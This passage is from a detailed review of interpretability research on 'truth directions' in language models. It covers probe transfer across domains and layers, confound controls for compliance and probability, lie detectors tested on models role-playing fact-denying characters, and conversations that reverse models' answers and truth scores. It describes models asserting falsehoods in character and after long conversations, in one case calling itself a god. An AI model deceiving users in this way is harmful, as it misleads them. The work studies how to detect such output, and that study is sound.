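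They also cite a more relevant 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues. Probes fitted to one dataset lost about 25 percent of their accuracy on new data, while probes fitted to more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks. The pigeons also improved with larger training sets, but the extra pictures changed the pigeons themselves. Fitting a probe to more datasets doesn't change the model, so if a broadly fitted probe succeeds in a domain outside its training data, the model probably had a shared direction all along that the narrower fits missed.

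### General and specific directions together

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one. A probe fitted to one domain finds a mixture of these directions, so it may fail in other domains even if a general direction exists. Probes may also transfer well between two domains even if each domain has its own direction as well.

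To separate the directions, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all domains, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another probe to what was left. If v is a direction of length 1, removing it means replacing each activation h with

h − (h·v)v

which makes its position along v zero. The first direction they found this way classified between 85 and 100 percent of the examples correctly, depending on the domain. The next few, all perpendicular to it and to each other, also worked across domains. "The" general truth direction is therefore one choice among several. After removing these and the directions that only some domains shared, the researchers could still fit a good probe to a single domain, and it usually did little better than chance elsewhere.

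This is good evidence that the activations contain information that predicts the labels in only one domain. It is less clear that the information concerns truth, because a confound specific to one dataset would produce the same result.

Ying and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation of which probes transfer. They compared each probe's direction with that of a probe fitted to the test domain. The usual measure of how closely two directions agree, the cosine, accounted for 56 percent of the variation in transfer scores. A modified version accounted for 98 percent:

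similarity = (w₁·Σw₂) / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights, and Σ records how much each number in the test activations varies and how much the numbers vary together. Suppose each activation has two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes' weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look almost opposed. The modified version is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the weights differ only on the second number, which varies much less than the first.

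The 98 percent figure is less informative than it looks, because the measure is mathematically the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly always right in a domain, another probe whose scores closely follow it will mostly be right too. The measure therefore shows which domains share a direction, but not why.

### Do the directions affect the model's answers?

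Ying and colleagues then tested whether a model uses these directions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions, each with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question they calculated

difference = log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

and measured how it changed when they shifted the activations along a truth direction. Directions specific to one domain raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In other words, the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one rose by about 5 percent or fell by about 7 percent. These shifts changed the model's confidence but did not reliably change which answer it preferred.

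On this evidence, the general direction does not meet the use standard. But Ying and colleagues included sycophancy data when fitting it, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, so a general direction fitted without sycophancy might have helped. The test also consisted entirely of factual questions, which favors directions fitted to facts. Because the effects are so small, a comparison with random directions of the same length would also be useful. Marks and Tegmark found much larger effects, but they asked the model to judge whether a statement was true, which may depend on different activations from recalling a name.

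### Negation from layer to layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Angelos Poulis, Mark Crovella and Evimaria Terzi fitted probes at every layer and varied how much work it takes to check a statement.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
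| Counting two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| One-step arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Three-step arithmetic | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

They also used two-step arithmetic and a task that requires two counts at once. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Probes for simple city facts were nearly perfect from layer 4. But on negations, the same probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones in layers 4 to 10, with an AUROC of about 0. By the middle layers, the probes worked on negations too.

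The two directions that Bürger and colleagues described explain this change, because the reversing direction is stronger than the general one only in the early layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction was ahead. Depending on the layer, a researcher who looked at only one could have concluded that this model represents truth across negation or that it doesn't. The choice of layer is less likely to explain the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they used late layers.

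Scores below chance can also have a simpler cause. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only the words of the statements. After being fitted to plain statements about cities, it got only 35 percent of the negated ones right, because it had memorized city-country pairs, all of which reappear with the opposite label. But this classifier was useless on new pairs, while the probes at layer 4 were nearly perfect on them. The early layers must therefore contain something the model has computed, presumably whether the city and the country belong together.

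Poulis and colleagues also placed each statement between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". For simple facts, negations and pairs of facts, the truth directions became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Probes fitted to one-step arithmetic nevertheless transferred better to these three tasks, averaging an AUROC of 1.0 with the question and 0.96 without it. Replacing the question with a meaningless phrase, "Green table running bright", did not have the same effect.

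The transfer from sums to cities may be the most impressive result in either study, because the two kinds of statement have almost nothing in common except being true or false. The transfer also holds for negations. An average of 0.96 across the three tasks means that the probes scored at least about 0.88 on negated statements, even if they were perfect on the other two tasks. A probe that detected only association would have scored far below 0.5 on those statements.

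### Is it the concept or the sum?

Probes transferred poorly to statements that required more steps. A probe fitted to counting two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on counting five, hardly better than chance, while a probe fitted to the five-city statements reached 0.82. The difficulty began with three cities. With two, the model can check whether both are in France without counting. In arithmetic, probes fitted to one-step equations did much worse on two steps, and those fitted to two steps scored below 0.65 on three. Poulis and colleagues found the same limits in the other three models they tested.

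People who cannot tell at a glance whether 37 × 48 = 1,786 still have the concept of truth, so the fairness standard requires asking whether the model itself could judge these statements. Poulis and colleagues argue that inability cannot explain the failure on five cities, because a probe can reach 0.82 there. The score shows that the activations contain some information about whether the stated number is right, but not that the model has judged the statement true or false. A rough estimate of how many German cities are in the list might be enough to produce that score.

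They did not test the models' own answers, which makes the 0.57 hard to interpret. If a probe reads a model's verdicts perfectly, and the model is right about 57 percent of the true statements and 57 percent of the false ones, the AUROC will be 0.57. The score could also be 0.57 if the model counts perfectly but the probe barely detects its verdicts. Comparing the probe's output with the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, would show which is happening.

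A model may also have the correct result without using it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave a small Gemma model three-digit additions, half of which it got wrong. Their probes still identified the first digit of the correct sum more than 90 percent of the time. A probe that placed the digits around a circle did well, but one that placed them along a straight line did poorly, so a probe can fail because it assumes the wrong arrangement.

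*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar problem inside four small models. All four could add numbers like 5 and 8 without error, but when a worked solution stated that 5 + 8 = 16 and concluded that Jane had 16 apples, they often accepted it. Their middle layers checked whether the two stated results matched, but the correct sum became available only in higher layers, after the check. When the researchers added one model's layer 22 activations to those at layer 1, that model became far better at catching these errors. If something similar happens with longer sums, the model has the right answer but does not compare it with the statement in time, so the probe would have no judgment of the statement's truth to detect.

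Bao and colleagues found that probes fitted to simple facts generally did better on MMLU, a set of exam questions, than probes fitted to MMLU itself. A poor score on MMLU is therefore weak evidence that a probe fails to transfer, since fitting a probe to the exam generally didn't improve the score. The results for counting five cities are stronger evidence against transfer, because a probe fitted to that task did much better than one fitted to an easier version.

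Poulis and colleagues used models with at most 9 billion parameters and no reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. A fairer test would let the model count or calculate in writing before it reaches the statement, and then apply a probe fitted to simple facts. The written work must not call the statement true or false, because the probe might then merely detect those words. If the probe succeeded, the original failure was probably in the calculation. If it still failed where the model was right, that would be evidence against the probe's direction.

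## Control tests against simpler explanations

A probe can transfer to new topics without tracking truth, because a confound may transfer just as well. When a chatbot answers a question, a true answer is usually more probable than a false one, and it does what the user asked. It also fits the helpful, honest character that post-training gave the model, and it tends to combine names that often appear together in the training data. A probe that tracked any one of these properties would look like a truth probe on most topics, so each property is a simpler possible explanation of a high score.

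Marks and Tegmark used negated sentences to test the explanation based on probability. Studies from 2026 add control tests for instruction following, a character's beliefs and unfamiliar names.

### Reversing a correlation

Suppose a user asks for the sum of 7 and 6, and the instructions require the answer in square brackets. A reply can be true or false, and in either case it can follow or break the instruction.

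| | Follows the instruction | Breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| True | 13 in square brackets | 13 in round brackets |
| False | 11 in square brackets | 11 in round brackets |

If the test data contain only true replies that follow the instruction and false replies that don't, a probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks compliance will both have an AUROC of 1 for separating true from false replies. Their results differ on true replies that violate the instruction and false replies that follow it. On these, the truth probe still has an AUROC of 1, but the compliance probe has an AUROC of 0 because it scores the false replies higher than the true ones.

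Many probes will respond to both truth and compliance. Suppose a probe adds *a* to its score for a true reply and subtracts *a* for a false one, and adds *b* for a compliant reply and subtracts *b* for a noncompliant one. The true but noncompliant reply, in round brackets, scores *a* − *b*, and the false but compliant reply, in square brackets, scores −*a* + *b*, so the true reply ranks higher only if *a* is larger than *b*. An AUROC near 0 therefore means compliance outweighs truth in the probe's score, but the probe may still respond to truth, and the model may still represent it.

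### Fifteen characters who deny the facts

Lie detectors are probes meant to show whether a model's reply is honest. To test them, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters who deny established facts (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*). Five are present-day types, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, five come from fiction, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter world, and five come from history, such as a medieval physician. Each character answered roughly 100 yes/no questions on which its beliefs are wrong. The prompt described the character ("You are a staunch conspiracy theorist") without telling the model what to answer. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the model playing the conspiracy theorist replied that the government had obviously faked it. As an ordinary assistant, the model replied that the landing was real.

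The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as ordinary assistants and wrongly in character. That left 1,486 questions and, with two replies per question from each model, 8,916 replies. The fairness standard is easy to meet here because the models had shown that they could give the correct answers.

Von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, regardless of what the character it is playing believes. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user is misinformed either way. It also suits a test for a concept of truth, because an actor playing a flat-earther still knows that the lines are false. But a probe that tracked what the assistant would normally say would score as well on this dataset as one that tracked truth, because the researchers dropped every question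 that the assistant got wrong.

The researchers first tested each reply after the prompt that had produced it. Every true reply followed the ordinary prompt and every false reply followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, the true reply was also more probable in 83 percent of pairs. The researchers then placed both replies after the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer differed between true and false replies. In this test, the true reply was improbable, out of character and contrary to the prompt's instructions.

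They also built three control datasets, each of which reverses one of these correlations.

- **Probability.** The model plays a game in which wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds, most of them answered wrongly, a wrong answer to the next question is always more probable than the right one.
- **Character's belief.** The prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 times 6 is 13, and states that the reply may agree or disagree with her. Neither answer breaks an instruction.
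- **Compliance.** The true answer is in the wrong brackets and the false one in the right brackets, as in the table above.

The next table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for the new probe and five of the earlier ones. Two of the earlier probes use plain and negated statements about cities and translations, and one of these two presents the statements as a chatbot's replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues placed an instruction to be honest or dishonest before a scientific fact. Cooney and colleagues had the model answer honestly or deceptively, then asked "Did you lie?" and read the activation at its answer. Cundy and Gleave used replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt.

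| Data used to fit the probe | Each reply after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Probability control | Belief control | Compliance control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Facts as replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
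| Repeating or contradicting the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With the shared prompt, the score of the probe based on instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. This is expected because the probe was fit using only true facts, with different instructions, so the data contained no examples of false statements to contrast with true ones.

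The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A likely reason is that the model answers in character. A conspiracy theorist who has just said that the Moon landing was real would consider that a lie. When the researchers put both replies after the ordinary assistant's prompt instead, the probe scored 0.991, so the drop did not come merely from giving the model a reply it would not have written.

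The compliance control was the hardest. The researchers tested nine earlier probes, counting the two based on facts separately, and seven scored below 0.2. Only one, derived from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", scored above chance. It scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on the character's belief, so it was hardly detecting truth either.

Von Klinski and colleagues' table only partly supports their suggestion that compliance helps explain why probes fail with the shared prompt. The probe with the lowest compliance score, 0.032, still had an AUROC of 0.901 when both replies followed the character prompt. Putting a number in the right brackets may be too different from staying in character for one to predict the other.

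The plain-facts probe's score of 0.070 is more puzzling, because its fitting data contained no instructions and so could not have mixed truth with compliance. Its direction must respond to compliance because of how the model represents replies. Perhaps the model represents something like "this is the right thing to say", which covers both facts and formats. A teacher might mark 13 in the wrong brackets as a wrong answer, but someone with the concept of truth can still see that 13 is the sum.

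The probability control also has a weakness, because the prompt gives the correct answer as a "factual assessment" before each reply in the game. A probe could therefore pass by detecting whether the reply matches that assessment, without any information about which numbers are prime.

### Building the controls into the probe

The new probe uses the facts presented as replies, plus questions with a forced answer. In one example, the prompt includes an instruction always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is the true answer, but it breaks the instruction, and the model assigns "No" more than 99 percent of the combined probability of the two answers.

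These questions remove compliance and probability as clues during fitting, so the perfect scores on those two controls are not surprising, as the researchers acknowledge. The other results are better evidence. The forced questions have one-word answers about simple facts, while the characters, who did not appear in the fitting data, reply in full sentences about cholera, horoscopes or the Moon landing. A version fitted only to cities and translations did about equally well, so the improvement did not depend on the chemical elements.

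Llama's activations must hold more than information about probability, compliance and the character's beliefs, because otherwise no choice of fitting data could have produced these scores. The model therefore retains information about the answer it would normally give, even while it plays someone who denies that answer. The earlier failures were failures of the probes and don't show that the model lacked this information. But von Klinski and colleagues did not alter any activations, so the use standard remains untested. The model might use this information to work out what a flat-earther would deny, or it might not use it at all.

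The probe did worst on fictional characters. With the shared prompt on Llama, its AUROC was 0.892 for the wizard and 0.894 for a citizen of the Federation from *Star Trek*, and on Gemma 3 it fell to 0.693 for the wizard. The researchers suggest that the model's information about detailed fictional worlds may be entangled with its information about the real one. The lower scores may also partly reflect a conflict between two kinds of truth, since the wizard's answers are true in the story. For example, the statement that a winged horse is a living animal is true in Harry Potter's world but false in ours, and Ying and colleagues would have labeled it a fictional truth.

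Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) built a control into the fitting data in another way. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, they had three small models answer trivia questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to tell whether the added word correctly described the answer. Correct and wrong answers were each followed by "True" and "False" equally often, and all four combinations were equally common. The probe therefore gets no help from the added word alone or from a feature of the answer alone, such as its length.

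Probes fitted in this way to one set of questions had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, across the three models. They beat conventional probes, which were fitted to correct and incorrect answers, in five of the six comparisons. On the original set of questions, the conventional probes did better in two of the three models. We would expect this pattern if the conventional probes relied on clues specific to the original data. But the two types of probe also read activations at different tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how they were fitted.

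Even with balanced labels, the probes could have scored above chance without any information about truth. They were neural networks with three hidden layers, which can combine two clues that are useless separately. Suppose 70 percent of correct answers are short and 70 percent of wrong answers are long. A probe could then judge the added word right when the answer is short and the word is "True", or when the answer is long and the word is "False". It would be correct 70 percent of the time. Bhandari and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. The linear results are safer evidence because a linear probe can't combine the clues unless the model has already done so. The linear method that did best on the original questions scored between 0.56 and 0.70 on the new ones, better than chance but not by much.

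### When is a list of controls complete?

On Gemma 4, Google's 2026 model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three controls. Anyone who had run only those tests would have concluded that the probe wasn't tracking probability, the character's belief or compliance. But with the shared character prompt, it scored 0.171, far below chance. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are probably other confounds they haven't identified.

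The probe may instead have followed the confounds the researchers did identify, but too weakly for any single control to reveal it. Suppose a probe adds 2 if a reply is true and 1 for each of the three confounds present, and subtracts the same amounts for any of these properties that are absent. In a control that reverses one confound and leaves the others equal, the true reply gets 2 − 1 = 1 and the false one gets −1, so the probe passes. With the character prompt, all three confounds count against the true reply, so it gets 2 − 3 = −1, the false one gets 1, and the probe fails. Researchers should therefore test confounds in combination as well as one at a time.

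The control for the character's belief may also have been too weak. The prompt about Nora only describes her opinion, whereas "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" makes the model speak as someone who holds the opinion. A probe's output could stay the same when a prompt describes someone's belief and still change when the model plays a character who holds it.

No list of controls can be shown to be complete. Brannon and Terrace's results with number displays became convincing partly because the monkeys then succeeded with numbers new to them. Likewise, passing a test its designers did not anticipate supports a truth probe more than passing another version of a control they had planned for. The new probe has done well with 15 unfamiliar characters on three models, never averaging below 0.900. But the same team built the probe and the tests, and each conversation had only one question. As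 with the infants and the climbing puppet, the next controls ought to come from researchers who doubt the result.

### Statements about invented things

Familiarity needs a different control, because true statements may contain names that the model has often seen together, and a test that uses only real things can't easily rule this out. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They used a program to generate the names from common letter sequences and checked that the names didn't match anything real or fictional. Other statements assigned invented drugs to invented diseases or defined invented words. The datasets also contained ordinary true and false statements, and negated versions of every kind of statement.

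The purpose was to test three assumptions behind earlier probes. First, most of these probes place truth and falsehood at opposite ends of a line, so they must classify every statement as one or the other. Second, their labels come from human reference works. We can look up whether Bissau is in Congo, but a model that never learned about Bissau has no judgment for a probe to detect. Third, most probes read only the last token, which assumes that the model's judgment is still represented at the end of the sentence.

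Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead fitted three linear probes, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false or about invented things) from everything else. The probes examine every token and learn which ones are informative. A final step converts their scores into three probabilities. They compared this method with earlier ones on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair, they added a "neither" option to the older two-way probes, used when a statistical test did not select exactly one of true and false.

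The two-way probes still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, and they transferred poorly between the topics of cities, drugs and words. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. The three-way probe was more accurate on the topic it was trained on and transferred better. To test whether the models used these directions, the researchers stopped a sentence just before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation along each probe's truth direction. They measured how much more this affected the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for the new direction, 0.41 for the one proposed by Bürger and colleagues, and 0.16 for the difference of averages. The difference of averages had been the most effective method in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, where the model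 judged a finished sentence instead of completing one.

How badly the two-way probes failed depends partly on whether a statement about something that doesn't exist is false or neither true nor false. Bertrand Russell held that "The present king of France is bald" is false because there is no such king, while P. F. Strawson thought it was neither true nor false. On Russell's view, "Staakess is in Marbate" is false and its negation is true, so a two-way probe that gave those answers would be right. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" as a lack of sufficient support in what the model has learned. But that definition also covers statements that are true or false when nobody knows which, such as the one about the number of stars in the Milky Way.

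The third signal also has a simpler explanation. All the statements labeled "neither" contain invented names, so a probe can identify them by unfamiliarity alone. Unfamiliarity could also explain the study's finding that truth and falsehood lie in directions that are not opposites. Suppose the first number in a hypothetical activation records truth and the second records familiarity. If the three classes were equally common, fitting by difference of averages would give these directions.

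| Class | Activation | Average of the other two classes | Direction for this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 1) | (−0.5, 0) | (1.5, 1) |
| False | (−1, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (−1.5, 1) |
| Invented | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −2) |

The cosine between the directions for "true" and "false" is (−2.25 + 1)/3.25, or about −0.38, whereas opposite directions would have a cosine of −1. This imaginary model still represents truth along a single line. The two directions fall short of being opposites only because both also separate familiar statements from unfamiliar ones. The finding is therefore compatible with a single truth direction and a separate signal for familiarity.

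A better control would use statements that contain familiar names but are neither true nor false about the real world. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added statements from fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob's home, in the Pacific Ocean. They first confirmed that familiarity is a confound. True statements were the most familiar on average, followed by false, fictional and invented ones, as measured by the probability the models gave to the main words.

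They then refitted the three-way study's type of probe on 21 models, counting either the invented or the fictional statements as true. The refitted probes rejected few of the true statements that the original probes had accepted, with a median below 2 percent for cities, 4 percent for drugs and 8 percent for words. This is weak evidence that the models' beliefs are stable, because refitting changes only the probe.

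Prompting had a much larger effect. The researchers placed 100 invented or fictional statements before a true one and asked the models whether that last statement was true, false or neither. After statements about invented cities, the models typically stopped accepting about half of the true statements about real cities that they had previously accepted. After fictional statements, they stopped accepting 27 percent, or 17 percent when the fictional statements were all true in their stories. Unfamiliar names therefore influence the models' answers as well as the probes, at least when the prompt contains a hundred of them. The researchers also note that familiarity may be correlated with other differences they could not control.

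A further study offers better evidence that the probe detects something relevant to behavior. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that two beliefs can be equally strong and yet differ in how well they fit with the rest. A model may accept "Oslo is in Norway" as firmly as "Paris is in France" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. They used probes to estimate how probable a statement P is for the model given another statement x that it doesn't reject, by giving it sentences of the form "Given x, P." The stability of P is

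stability = (number of x that leave P believed) / (number of x tested)

They then challenged 12 models repeatedly in conversation and compared statements that the probe had rated equally probable. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic, the models shifted more on the less stable statements. A probe that responded only to surface features of its fitting data would be unlikely to predict this. But obscure statements could be both less stable and easier to argue a model out of, so familiarity could still explain the result.

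### Where a truth direction might come from

Language models learn to separate true statements from false ones in their activations without being explicitly trained to do so. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that this happens because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that claims the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat. A model that tracks whether the text so far is true can therefore predict the rest better.

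They tested this in an artificial world where each subject has one correct attribute, as a capital has its country. Every training example contained two subject-attribute pairs. In a share ρ of the examples, both attributes were correct, and in the others both were random. With a large number of possible attributes, knowing which type of example it is reading improves a model's prediction of the second attribute by

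H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on average. That is 1 bit if half of the examples are true and still 0.08 bits if 99 percent are. A small network trained on the second mixture memorized the correct pairs within 1,000 batches of examples. Only after about 7,500 batches did its activations begin to separate true examples from false ones along a line, and at about that time it also became less confident about the second attribute after a false first pair.

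The network computes this through a simple cancellation in its activations. The contributions of a subject and its correct attribute roughly cancel, so a true pair leaves a small remainder and a mismatched pair leaves a large one. The network then rescales its activations to a standard length, which turns this difference in size into one that a linear probe can detect. The rescaling also makes the next prediction sharper after a true pair.

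Some evidence suggests that larger models behave as the hypothesis predicts. When Llama-3-8B completed sentences about the languages people speak, the correct word was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations along the truth direction tended to raise the correct word's probability, even after false sentences. The evidence about ordinary text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label marks events that the article presents as not having happened, so the resignation in "The minister did not resign" would be labeled "certainly false" even though the sentence may well be true.

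A state can amount to a concept even if it exists only because it helps to predict words, since what training rewarded doesn't determine what a state represents. Denying this repeats the mistake in Shanahan's argument. Pigeons learned to match pictures because matching earned them food, but nobody concludes that they learned a concept of food. Children probably also benefit from noticing that people who have said false things are likely to say more of them.

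The mechanism inside the small network is a better reason for doubt. It compares a pair with what the network has memorized, so for this network "true" means "matches the pairing I have seen most often". Association alone can't explain why probes in larger models work on negated sentences, but the pressure from the text could. "Paris is not in Japan" is true and should tend to appear among other true statements, so a model would predict text better by combining association with "not". Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as only one way a truth direction could arise, and they leave logical relations between statements for later work.

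Their account gives researchers another reason to test truth probes on popular misconceptions. In the artificial world, the most frequent attribute is always the correct one, but when most writers repeat a misconception and a few careful ones correct it, the most frequent claim is false.

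## Whether truth representations follow the facts or the conversation

Most of the experiments so far gave the model a single statement or question. In a long conversation, a user may propose a game, argue a point or ask the model to play a character, and by the end the model may assert things it would have denied at the start. If its truth scores reverse along with its answers, they can't help check those answers.

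Two studies seem to conflict on whether truth representations follow the conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the truth scores of statements about a conversation's topic can reverse during the conversation. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that models playing historical figures repeated the figures' errors, but the truth scores of those errors hardly rose.

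Truth scores might follow any of three things. On the factual reading, the activations represent whether a statement is true. On the speaker reading, they represent whether the statement is true according to whoever is speaking, including any character the model plays. On the expected-answer reading, they represent whether the statement is the answer expected at that point in the conversation. The table shows which answer should get the higher truth score under each reading when a user asks, "Does the Sun orbit the Earth?"

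| Situation | Factual reading | Speaker reading | Expected-answer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers as an ordinary assistant | No | No | No |
| The assistant has agreed to give wrong answers | No | No | Yes |
| The model plays a medieval astronomer | No | Yes | Yes |
| The astronomer has agreed to give wrong answers | No | Yes | No |

Only a state that fits the factual reading would be good evidence for a concept of truth, because someone with that concept distinguishes what is true from what anyone believes or says. A state that fits the speaker reading might still be a belief-like representation, if it guides what the character does.

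### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues used yes/no questions about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and about what kind of system the model is. They gave each question to Google's Gemma 3 27B twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No" in the model's own turn, and recorded the activation at that word. "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often. They then fitted a linear probe to separate the correct answers from the wrong ones, and measured

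margin = score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer

added up over all the questions. A negative margin means that the wrong answers now score higher.

In the opposite-day test, the user says it is opposite day and tells the model to give the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply is that since it is *not* opposite day, it will *not* do so. Two examples follow, including one where the model states that the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun. After these few exchanges, the margin on new science questions was negative. Gemma's own answers had reversed too, falling from 99 percent correct to 12 percent. A direction that the researchers had fitted to ethical questions also reversed, and Qwen3 14B showed similar changes.

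We would see this result if the probe tracks the expected answer rather than the true one. In ordinary conversations the two are usually the same, so a probe fitted to those conversations may track either.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe to ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions together, still labeling the answers by the facts. The expected answer is correct in the ordinary versions and wrong in the opposite-day ones, so it no longer predicts the labels. The new probe scores correct answers higher in both settings, even though Gemma gives the opposite answers on opposite day. Gemma's activations on opposite day must still contain information about the correct answers.

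### Answers that reverse and answers that don't

The researchers then applied the corrected direction to two longer conversations. In one, which they took from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some religious traditions regard as energy centers in the body, and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma had not produced either conversation. The researchers replayed the text as if it had, then tested general questions and questions on the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience.)

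The margin for general questions stayed positive in both conversations, but the margin for questions on the topic became negative. The percentage of questions Gemma answered correctly changed in a similar way.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
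| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The consciousness questions are weak evidence because their correct answers are disputed. The chakra questions are better evidence, since the researchers chose that conversation for its less ambiguous answers. Gemma went from answering most of them correctly to answering none correctly.

The scores also depended on which side Gemma was taking. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores went back and forth as Gemma switched between the two roles. When the researchers ended the chakra conversation with a request to review it for problems and a reply criticizing the earlier answers, the scores moved partway back. A conversation about consciousness that Gemma conducted itself had much the same effect as the replayed one.

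Text presented as a story in Gemma's turn had a much weaker effect. After a science fiction story about a civilization inside the Sun, the scores for questions about its content barely changed. A story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. So having the false claims in the prompt can't by itself explain the reversals.

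The factual reading doesn't explain why the chakra answers reversed. The speaker reading explains both the reversal and the story results, because a character who preaches about chakras believes in them, while the author of a story doesn't have to believe it. It also fits the corrected direction, because someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers. Lampinen and colleagues also attribute the changes to the role Gemma is playing rather than to a change in what it knows or believes.

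The expected-answer interpretation could still be right, because the corrected probe may have learned an exception for that one game. Suppose Gemma's activations recorded the expected answer in one coordinate during ordinary conversation and in another on opposite day. A probe with weights (1, −1) on those coordinates would favor the correct answer in both settings. In the chakra conversation, which uses the ordinary coordinate, it would favor the wrong answer, as the corrected probe did. To rule this out, researchers could test the corrected direction on a game absent from the fitting data, such as one in which wrong answers earn points.

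We also don't know whether Gemma uses this direction, because the researchers read it after the answer was in the text. In another test, they shifted activations just before the answer, along a direction that distinguishes questions whose correct answer is "Yes" from those whose correct answer is "No". With no earlier conversation, this made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same shift made it more likely to answer "No". A direction's effect on behavior can therefore change during a conversation, which complicates any test of the use standard.

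### Playing a historical figure

Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters: ten real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they compared 120 falsehoods that the character would probably have believed with 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. If truth scores follow only the facts, playing Darwin should affect both kinds of falsehood equally. If they follow Darwin's beliefs, the falsehoods he believed should come to score as more true than the others.

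The researchers fitted a probe to plain statements from Marks and Tegmark's data. They then put each test statement in the user's turn and read the activation at its last token. To make scores comparable between models, they converted each score s to

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

where F and T are the average scores of known false and true statements. A typical falsehood therefore gets 0 and a typical truth gets 1. From the scores they calculated two measures:

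shift = score after the change − score before it

gap = shift for believed falsehoods − shift for rejected falsehoods

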